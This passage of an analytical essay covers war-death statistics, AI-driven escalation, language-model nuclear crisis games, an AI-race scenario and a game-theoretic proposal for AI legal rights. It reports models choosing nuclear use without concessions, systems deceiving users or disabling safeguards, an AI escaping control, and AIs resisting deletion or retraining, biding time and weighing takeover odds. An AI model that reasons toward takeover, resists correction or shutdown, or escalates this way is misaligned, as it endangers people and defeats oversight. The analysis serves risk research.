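Here x_min is the threshold, 7,061, and α − 1 is 0.53. The chance falls slowly as size increases. Of the wars that reach any given size above the threshold, 69% reach twice that size and 30% reach ten times that size. Clauset illustrates this with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the present average, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

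Only 51 of the 95 wars passed the threshold, so to get the chance for any new war we multiply by 51/95, or 0.537. For a war twice as deadly as the Second World War, with about 33.3 million battle deaths, this gives

0.537 × (33,300,000 / 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 165. For a war that kills eight billion people, roughly everyone alive, it gives

0.537 × (8,000,000,000 / 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.00033

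or about 3 in 10,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached almost the same figures in his book *Only the Dead* (2019), with 1 in 200 for the first and 3 in 10,000 for the second. He also used Correlates of War data, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic and not independent evidence. The margin of error in α alone would allow anything from about 1 to 9 in 10,000 for the second figure.

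At the historical rate, about 52 wars start in a century. That makes the chance of at least one war twice as deadly as the Second World War about 27%, and the chance of one that kills eight billion people about 1.7%. The next table gives the chances for the worst war of a century, using the same size classes as the invented AI example near the start.

| Worst war of a century | Chance under the power law |
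|---|---|
| Under 10,000 battle deaths | almost 0% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 13% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 71% |
| 100 million to 8 billion | 15% |
| 8 billion or more | 1.7% |

The sizes of past wars form a continuum of severity, and a much stronger one than in the invented example. Nearly all the probability is on wars that kill a great many people but leave most of humanity alive. If AI disasters followed the same curve, the hopeful argument would be right about how their sizes are distributed. That would be little comfort, because a century without a disaster that killed a million people would be unusual.

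Stephen Clare, who researches the risk of war between great powers, used Braumoeller's figures to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099. He doubled the chance per war to 6 in 10,000 because battle deaths leave out civilians, and total deaths in the Second World War were more than four times battle deaths. If the risk of war has not changed since 1945, he estimated, the chance is about 2.3%. If wars have since become 80% rarer and half as likely to grow that large, it is about 0.2%. Clare gave the first possibility a 35% probability and the second 65%, for an overall estimate of 0.95%.

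### Where most of the deaths are

Whenever α is below 2, the few largest events cause most of the deaths, even if sizes form a continuum. The table applies the formula to 1,000 wars, the number expected in about 1,900 years at the historical rate.

| Battle deaths per war | Number of wars | Battle deaths in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 554 | at most 4 million |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 315 | 10 million |
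| 100,000 to 1 million | 93 | 29 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 27 | 86 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 8 | 252 million |
| Over 100 million | 3 | depends on the largest possible war |

From the second row to the fifth, each row has about 30% as many wars as the one above it but almost three times as many deaths. If α were above 2, the number of deaths would also fall from row to row.

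The last row depends on the largest number of people a war could kill. If that limit were one billion, those three wars would kill about 1.7 billion people between them. If it were eight billion, they would kill about 5.3 billion. In both cases they account for more than four fifths of all the deaths, even though no war of that size has happened. Without a limit, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite.

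Deaths in the historical record are concentrated too, though less extremely. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, studied deaths from armed conflict, including civilian deaths, in every year from 1400 to 2000. Conflict killed at least 0.1% of the world's population in 22% of those years. These deadlier years accounted for 76% of the deaths, with each year's deaths measured as a share of the world's population at the time.

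A forecast of "many disasters of different sizes" can therefore mislead if we picture the typical one. More than half of the 1,000 wars in the table would be too small for most people elsewhere to remember. Most short periods include none of the rare, very large wars, and a century without one looks safe. A government that prepared for the average of recent wars would thus usually prepare for much less than the true average.

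### A limit on the number of victims

The average death toll of wars can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) developed a method that accounts for this limit. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each of which killed at least 3,000 soldiers and civilians, and scaled every death toll up to a world of 7.2 billion people. China's Three Kingdoms period killed the largest share of humanity, about 19%, though over several generations.

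They then stretched the scale so that it had no upper end. If H is the world population, L the smallest conflict they include and Y the number of deaths, the stretched value is

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

The stretch hardly changes the death tolls of known wars. With L at 145,000, their figure of 73 million for the Second World War becomes about 73.4 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and that of a war that killed 99% would rise from 7.1 billion to about 33 billion. If a war killed everyone, its toll would become infinite. The usual mathematics for extreme events applies on this scale, and the results can be converted back into real deaths.

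The tail was still extremely heavy, equivalent to an α of about 1.63 in Clauset's formula. Cirillo and Taleb used the fitted curve to calculate what they call the shadow mean, the average over a very long history. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths in today's terms, the shadow mean was 37 million deaths, about twice the average for recorded conflicts. They found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, before any scaling, occurred 93 years apart on average, so sixty or seventy years without one is weak evidence that the world has changed.

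Many of the old death tolls are doubtful. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million, and the true number may be much lower than any of them. When Cirillo and Taleb repeated their analysis with random values between the lowest and highest estimates, and with some conflicts left out, the shape of the tail barely changed.

Their limit makes the average finite but does not rule out near-extinction. On their fitted values, a conflict that has passed the 145,000 mark has about a 7 in 10,000 chance of killing 99% of humanity, compared with about 18 in 10,000 without the limit. The method corrects only the very end of the curve and still assumes that the same curve holds from the largest known wars almost up to the limit.

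### Other curves that fit

That assumption is hard to check because several curves fit the wars we have seen about equally well but give different probabilities for larger ones. Clauset himself, with Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, compared a power law with other heavy-tailed curves in 2009 and found no reason to prefer it for the data on wars. One of the other curves was the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. It also allows for enormous wars, but their probability eventually falls much faster with size than under a power law.

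Grilo tested how much the choice of curve matters. He fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years, first using soldiers' deaths from 1816 to 2014 and later using the longer record from 1400. The table gives the yearly chance of human extinction for two of these curves. The generalised Pareto, which Cirillo and Taleb also used, is a more flexible relative of the power law.

| Curve | 1816 to 2014 | 1400 to 2000 |
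|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.012% | practically 0 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0 | 0.035% |

Which of the two curves gives the higher risk depends on the data. With the first set, the power law gives about the same risk as Clare's estimate and the flexible curve gives none. With the second, the flexible curve gives a risk of more than 3% a century and the power law gives almost none. The curves at the top of Grilo's range are less plausible, because they put the risk at about 5% a year. At that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

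Grilo concluded that he should rely on the years whose death tolls came closest to extinction. He fitted simple power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. The estimated yearly risk of extinction was about 12 in 100,000 with roughly the deadliest half, about 1 in 100,000 with only the years in which conflict killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and about 9 in a trillion with the 32 deadliest years. He thinks the lower estimates make sense because deaths can't exceed the population, so the curve has to become steeper somewhere.

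The last figure is much less reliable than one based on 32 data points would normally be. The deadliest years were in the first half of the 17th century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War, so many of the points probably come from one war. Years of the same war are likely to have similar death tolls, which alone could make the curve appear to drop sharply. The 17th-century years also rank as the deadliest only after a correction for missing records, and without it the worst years are those of the two world wars. The catalogue's compiler estimated that the catalogue includes only 3% to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400 and 90% in 1900, but warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Even the deadliest year killed only about 1% of humanity, so any estimate of the risk of extinction extrapolates to a death toll about a hundred times larger than any in the data.

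### Clare's replies to Grilo

Clare agreed that his own estimate was probably too high and that he should have given more weight to other curves. But he thought Grilo's estimate was much too low. Grilo's preferred figure from the first set of data amounted to one extinction in about 15 trillion years, which Clare found hard to believe in a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, active research on biological weapons and several conflicts that involve nuclear powers. If that figure were the starting point, hardly any evidence could raise the estimated risk to a level worth worrying about.

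He also objected to counting years instead of wars, since the years of a long war aren't separate events. Grilo answered that a war's death toll can mislead too, because people go on having children during the war. A war that killed eight billion people over a century might still leave many people alive. World population grew by nearly 5% between 1939 and 1945, despite the Second World War.

Greenblatt criticised Grilo for combining the curves by taking a median. The median extinction risk among the 100 curves that fitted best was about 6 in 100 trillion a year, while the mean was 0.13% a year. The choice matters because the curves disagree widely. If ten curves are equally plausible, and one gives a 1% risk while the other nine give none, the overall risk is 0.1%, but the median is zero. Greenblatt seems right about this. However, a mean of 0.13% a year adds up to about 12% a century, far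 more than Clare's estimate, because a few curves with very high risks dominate it. Grilo's reply that such curves deserve little weight is reasonable, though it doesn't follow that the power law deserves none. If the power law got a weight of 10% and every other curve implied almost no risk, the chance of extinction would be about 0.17% a century. Forecasters from the group Samotsvety, who were sceptical of the power law at this extreme, put the risk for this century at 0.1%.

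Another of Grilo's arguments is harder to answer. To get a yearly extinction risk from war like Clare's, one must assume that a war that kills 10% of humanity within a year has about a 15% chance of killing everyone. A simple power law with Clauset's exponent puts that chance at 30%, but it also gives a war that kills eight billion people a 30% chance of killing 80 billion. There aren't that many people, so the power law must overstate the risk above some death toll, and that toll could easily be lower than eight billion. Armies may collapse before they can reach the last islands and farms, and Clare had wondered how the Second World War could have killed every farmer in Australia. He called the 15% high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and allowed that his estimate might be ten times too large.

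Clauset, whose figures prompted much of this work, told Grilo that such calculations were fun but not science. He doubted that anyone could assume wars would keep following the same distribution for so long.

Clare raised a related doubt that matters more for AI. He thinks the Second World War was so large partly because new weapons and a more connected world had changed how much harm a war could do, and that the limits have changed again since. For most of the period Clauset's list covers, no state could have killed everyone. If some very large wars can now escalate until they kill everyone, the distribution of war sizes would have a second peak that doesn't appear in the data on past wars, even if a single curve fits those data well.

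## Wars between states armed with AI

The sizes of past wars are a guide to future wars only if wars keep growing in the same way. In 2018, Clauset described the sizes of past wars but did not explain them. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) asked how a few wars become so large. A war could start with intense fighting, last a long time, or become more intense as it goes on.

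### How wars grow

They used yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 for 299 civil wars and 22 international ones. They calculated an escalation factor for each pair of consecutive years by dividing the later year's deaths by the earlier year's. If a war killed 5,000 people in its first year and then had factors of 2, 1, 10 and 0.5, it would kill 10,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 50,000 in the next four years, for a total of 175,000 over all five years.

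A war's length explained little of its death toll. One civil war in Ethiopia had killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949. Most large wars escalated from fighting that wasn't unusually intense at the start. With each additional year, a war had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Falls of the same size were about as common. Intensity stayed the same in 44% of cases, but this figure is too high because the source often spreads a total evenly over several years.

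Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to de-escalate. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states, but they had only 97 escalation factors from 18 of those wars.

They then simulated wars by drawing a length, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors at random from the historical data. For civil wars, the simulated sizes closely matched the real ones. When they left escalation out, the simulation produced very small and very large civil wars but too few with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

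The model had to be adapted for wars between states. Making the first year 20 times as deadly and removing the tendency of large wars to calm down gave a fairly good match, but too few of the very largest wars. Drawing two escalation factors per year instead of one fixed that. This shows that fast escalation, with no tendency for large wars to calm down, is enough to produce wars like those of the last 200 years. It is weaker evidence that the real wars grew this way, since other versions of the model fit about as well.

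### What AI could change

A simpler model, in which the fighting either doubles or halves in intensity at each step, shows how speed and brakes interact. The table gives the chance that the fighting ends up at least 64 times as intense as it began.

| Steps before the war ends | 40% chance of doubling at each step | 50% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.9% | 11% | 33% |
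| 32 | 2.1% | 19% | 60% |

Extra steps add very little risk if the fighting tends to calm down, but every extra step matters if the fighting is at least as likely to grow as to shrink.

AI could increase the number of steps in a war by helping armies choose targets and plan responses in minutes. It seems likely to speed up the fighting more than the peacemaking, because ceasefires depend on talks between people who distrust each other, and leaders have to persuade their own side to accept the terms. If both sped up equally, wars would have the same number of steps in less time.

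Fear of being too slow could also start a war. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article, Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND warned that AI might make people think they will lose if they hesitate. If a country believed its rival's AI could find all of its missiles, it might want to fire them before they were destroyed. However, in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning systems could help prevent escalation if people understand its risks better. A system that quickly recognised a false alarm would give leaders more time.

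AI may weaken the forces that slow wars down. Clauset and colleagues suggest that large civil wars calm down because the fighters run short of recruits, people grow tired of war, or other countries press for peace. States can fight for longer because they can tax and conscript. An army of drones needs fewer recruits and leaves fewer grieving families, which could let rebel groups keep fighting as states do and let states fight even longer. Supply would still limit wars, since drones need chips, factories and electricity, which an enemy can destroy. But the limit would depend more on industry and less on population.

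Using machines in place of soldiers could raise or lower the number of deaths in war. Governments might start more wars if their own soldiers were safe, but each battle would involve fewer people, and accurate weapons can destroy a target with less harm to its surroundings. The worst case is a war in which machines do the fighting and civilians are the main targets. Clauset's data, which count battle deaths, would miss most of the harm in such a war.

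AI may also increase the number of groups that can cause mass death. If a small group could make a deadly pathogen, it could kill a million people without the years of escalation in which generals or taxpayers can halt a war. Such an attack would fall outside the historical pattern, which comes from wars that had to pass through the middle sizes to become large.

### Crisis games with language models

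AI could also influence decisions to escalate. Researchers have tested this by having language models play national leaders. In Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which used invented countries, most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes GPT-4's reasoning in a 2024 Stanford experiment: "We have it! Let's use it." The models in these studies are now several generations old.

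Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower against another model or a copy of itself, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced, truthfully or not, what they would do.

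| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press reports of a 95% rate of nuclear escalation confused two results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for nuclear threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (20 of 21).

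Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. In the wars that Clauset and colleagues studied, fighting was about as likely to fall as to rise. If models like these advised both sides in a real war and leaders took the advice, the right-hand column of the table of steps might be the best guide.

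GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out. A model's restraint in a slow crisis may therefore be a poor guide to its advice in a fast one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

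When both sides used the same model, the results varied widely. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, but the results suggest a military form of common-cause failure. If rival armies bought the same model, they would share its flaws, and neither side would be cautious where the other was not.

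The rules of the game probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, so the models could not aim for a lasting stalemate. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level choice more extreme, but never milder. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that such abstract games give limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more realistic conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at risk. It usually stayed limited, and most simulations ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Such wars would be terrible disasters of middle size. But Keay required the model to weigh escalation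 against restraint at each decision, which may have produced some of the restraint he found.

The largest test is by the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models made nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

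This result is closer to Payne's than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the chance that at least one of them would do so within 16 turns is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. A small chance per decision can therefore add up to a large chance over a whole crisis, even if neither side reacts to what the other has done.

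The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked exactly the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of the time) than when they advised the United States (10%), though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

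None of these experiments shows what a government would do with such advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues are more worried that AI tools will make nuclear threats seem normal, because leaders could see such threats on every list of options. They had no human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether experts would have threatened less.

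### A crisis with no single plotter

The crisis games start with two states already in conflict. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how the world might reach such a conflict. He considers this the most typical way for a catastrophe to happen, though he doesn't predict that one will.

In his story, safety methods work well enough for companies to keep using their AI. Systems sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off safeguards, and some accidents kill people, but the benefits are so large that no accident seems reason enough to stop. At least three companies are within six months of one another. Then, over six months to three years, AI goes from transforming the economy to far exceeding people at everything. By then, armies and intelligence services partly control the companies, and nobody has a plan for taking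 full control.

Five dangers grow at once during this period:

- A state that fears falling behind starts a war.
- A government or a terrorist group uses AI for mass killing, perhaps with a new disease.
- One company becomes too powerful for any government to control.
- One country becomes able to dominate all the others.
- An AI system escapes human control.

Each danger makes the others worse. Governments rush because they fear that another country will dominate, and each can truthfully say that a rival left it no choice. Rushing makes it more likely that an AI escapes.

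Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. The First World War fits his description of a disaster that nobody planned, but it ended and most of the countries involved recovered. The comparison therefore supports his account of how the catastrophe starts better than his claim that it would be irreversible.

Some invented numbers show how much that last claim matters. If each of the five dangers independently has a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one disaster in five is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The remaining 31% is the chance that disaster strikes but people recover. Disasters in Hobbhahn's world could therefore fall along a continuum of severity. Most would be total only if nearly every disaster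 led to a permanent loss of control, which is more plausible for an escaped AI or a successful seizure of power than for a war.

In the comments, one reader objected that such a slow transition would almost certainly include a warning shot. He thought an AI failure that killed dozens of people in one incident would be enough. Hobbhahn replied that by then even severe loss of life would look small next to AI's benefits. The reader pointed out that nuclear accidents had led voters in Germany and Italy, but not in France, to reject nuclear power. This suggests a warning shot may stop some countries but not others, which would do little to slow a race between them.

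Another reader thought that a clever actor could steer governments towards small agreements. He may be right, but in Hobbhahn's story somebody has to do this within three years, while all five dangers need attention.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for controlling such a race is to let states threaten each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let a rival build AI vastly better than its own, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project first, and because every state knows this, none would try to build such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

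The attacks would start small. A state might bribe an engineer to ruin a training run, then try a cyberattack, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds poisoning models and disrupting the chip supply. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Such efforts have had mixed results, since North Korea built the bomb anyway. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making the threat of attack safer by placing data centres far from cities, using AI to help with inspections and agreeing which projects are acceptable.

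The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks MAIM is worth preparing for but doubts that states would act that way by default. It works only if each state believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt to build it, and would risk a war to stop it. States have rarely attacked a rival to prevent a future danger, even when the danger was clearer than that of superintelligence.

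Gradual progress makes the problem worse. Suppose an attack would certainly stop a project but has a 20% chance of starting a war, and that a war would be as bad as letting the rival succeed. An attack then makes sense only if the project has more than a 20% chance of success. If a rival advances in ten stages, each with a 5% chance of producing decisive AI, no single stage justifies an attack, yet the total chance of success is about 40%. A state that looked ahead would consider the total chance and attack early, but its leaders would have to justify to their own people risking a war over a slightly larger data centre.

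Sabotage might also gain little time. Its supporters expect delays of months, and thezvi isn't confident of even that. He expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. Companies could also hide their projects or spread them over many sites, though this would make the projects somewhat less efficient.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports deterrence in general, says that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, states could stop a rival only by threatening to attack it with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. As long as quiet sabotage works, states can respond to a dangerous project with limited harm. If only missiles work, they have to choose between doing nothing and risking a major war, and medium-sized disasters become less likely than either.

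### When the historical pattern would hold

Under the power law for past wars, a large war has about a 30% chance of becoming ten times deadlier, however many people it has already killed. The power law would still hold for wars between states armed with AI if that stayed roughly true. The table starts with 1,000 hypothetical wars that have each killed 10,000 people. In the second column, the chance is always 30%. In the other two, it changes once a war has killed a million people, to 10% in one column and 90% in the other.

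| Deaths | Always 30% | 10% above a million | 90% above a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 63 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Over 1 billion | 2 | 0 | 66 |

The last column has two peaks because nearly three quarters of the wars that kill more than a million people go on to kill more than a billion.

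The chance stays near 30% only if leaders can still stop a war after it has become terrible. They need time to decide, an enemy that responds to concessions, and weapons that stop when ordered to. Armies must still run short of something as they fight, and enough states must stay out of the war. The military AI on the two sides must not share a flaw that makes both escalate at once. Better early warning or reliable limits on sabotage could lower the chance towards 10%.

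Several changes would push the chance towards 90%. Armies might automate their responses to large attacks because people react too slowly, or factories without workers might replace weapons as fast as the enemy destroys them. Engineered diseases would keep spreading after both governments had agreed to peace. Nuclear weapons may have already raised the chance, even without AI.

In all three columns, 910 of the 1,000 wars are the same. States could fight many wars using AI over several decades, and learn a great deal from them, without finding out which column described their wars.

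## Salib and Goldstein on living with misaligned AI through trade and law

Trade gives states something to lose in a war. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems a similar reason to keep the peace, by letting them sign contracts, own property and sue. If this worked, people could live for a long time alongside AI systems whose goals they don't share, and they could remain partly disempowered.

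### Why both sides would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain the system whenever it likes, and it often has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. A capable AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and the police and the government would then side with the owner. The company gets the benefit of replacing the AI, but everyone shares the risk of how it reacts.

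The table shows their model of this situation. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans can attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attacks humans by doing anything that permanently stops them from pursuing their own goals. Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an aggressive one it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

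Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted could bring peace, but a fragile one. Suppose the right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 when it obeys people who exploit it, and lowers people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The arrangement also makes it dangerous for people to stop exploiting the AI, because its best response would be to attack them.

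### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein want to make small, ordinary contracts between people and AI systems enforceable. The two sides can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Under a smaller contract, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use for its own goals. It would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Corporations already have such rights, although they aren't human and often want different things from their customers.

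In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have by attacking.

This result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, the result holds for anyone who discounts the future by less than about 20% a year. With one exchange a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year. Billions of contracts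 could easily provide enough trade, but the yearly gain has to be large compared with what a war could seize.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects the other to attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their game has become a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both stable. We can also use their payoffs to calculate how confident each side must be that the other will be peaceful in order to choose peace itself.

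| Value of lasting peace to each side | Confidence needed to choose peace |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 4% |

At 1,667 exchanges, peace is possible but requires near certainty about the other side. If trade is worth several times as much as an attack, a little trust is enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* reaches a similar conclusion from another game, in which people choose between trusting an AI and striking first. Peace is stable in that game only as long as the AI would be worse off fighting people who trust it.

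Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI is still weak, because making that sacrifice would be a sign that people intend to cooperate. They respond to the worry that such rights would be hard to withdraw by arguing that people would probably unite against AI after a frightening incident and override the rights. This may be true, but it weakens the signal, because an AI that expects to lose its rights in the next panic, perhaps because of something another AI did, has less reason to rely on them.

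There is some evidence that trade favours peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) say in *An Economic Theory of War* that trade between states may support peace only when countries don't fear that their partners will cut them off. An AI that buys its electricity and chips from people would have good reason to fear this. All of this evidence also comes from conflicts between humans, who can't copy themselves or do without one another's work.

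### Whether AI would rather earn than steal

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, said in the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that an early version of the paper matched many of his own thoughts. He makes a related argument that AI systems of limited power would usually gain more by working within the law than by trying to seize control, because a takeover can fail, someone may expose the plan, and the fighting destroys things the winner wanted. A system much more productive than people could become extremely rich legally. Barnett thinks it would then have as little reason to rob people as a billionaire has to rob a minimum-wage worker.

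Suppose an AI could lawfully get 90% of what it would gain from a successful takeover, and would get nothing if the attempt failed. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it could lawfully get only 10%, a chance of 11% would be enough. So generous laws make a risky takeover less attractive, as long as the AI has no way to reduce that risk.

Critics reply that a law-abiding AI might only be waiting, like the one in Yudkowsky's example, and use the time to gather money, trust and allies. Another weakness of the billionaire comparison is that a poor worker can't build a rival billionaire, while people who own data centres can train new AI systems. An AI might therefore consider those people a threat even if they were poor and slow.

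Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal works only for AIs within a certain range of power. People can control weak systems without giving them rights, and a system that could defeat everyone while losing almost nothing would have no reason to respect rights. They think the range in between is wide, because even an AI that would probably win has reason to avoid a war in which it would lose a lot. They also describe how rights could postpone a conflict and make it worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become far stronger, and attack when people could no longer win.

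To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, and any general right to privacy. Systems would have to report how they use their computing power and stay out of weapons and political influence. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped an AI gain power, since an AI that secretly improved itself might not have hurt anyone yet. These rules are sensible, but enforcing them requires inspectors who can still understand what the systems are doing.

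### What people could still sell

Trade can protect people over the long run only if they have something to sell. At first, people own nearly all the land, chips and power stations. Once AI systems have bought what they want of these, people have to sell their labor instead.

Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could lead AI to keep hiring people even after it became better than them at every job. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers with robots, but chip time spent steering robots couldn't be spent finding primes. If chips are scarce, the AI may choose to pay people to do the maintenance instead. It gains more from handing over routine jobs as its other work becomes more valuable.

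None of this guarantees a living wage, because the AI would pay people at most the value of the resources it saves by hiring them. Suppose a repair takes a person a day, or the AI two hours on one chip. If an hour of chip time is worth $100 in its best other use, a person can earn up to $200 a day. If chips become plentiful and an hour is worth only $1, a person can earn at most $2 a day, even though people still have a comparative advantage in repairs.

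AI could also raise the cost of living. If solar panels on the land that feeds one person could instead run chips that earn $50 a day, that person's food will cost about $50 a day or more. A daily wage of $20 would then be far too low to live on, even if it buys plenty today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the problem would be worst if energy were the scarce resource. People need energy to stay alive, so the AI would save more by taking it from them than by hiring them. The two hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion power, and that chips, which people can live without, would then be the scarce resource.

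Low wages are also a safety problem. If workers produce less than the food, land and energy they use are worth to the AI, the AI gains by getting rid of them and loses little trade. People might still live comfortably on rents, dividends or pensions, but that income depends on AI systems respecting human property.

### Whether property rules would keep including people

Supporters of the trade argument think AI systems would want property to be secure for their own sake. If a society allowed one group to be robbed, other groups would wonder whether they were next. Rich countries don't confiscate the savings of people over 80, although few of them work and they could hardly fight back. AI systems may also have reason to worry about becoming outdated, since newer models will overtake them, and rules that protect outdated humans could protect them too.

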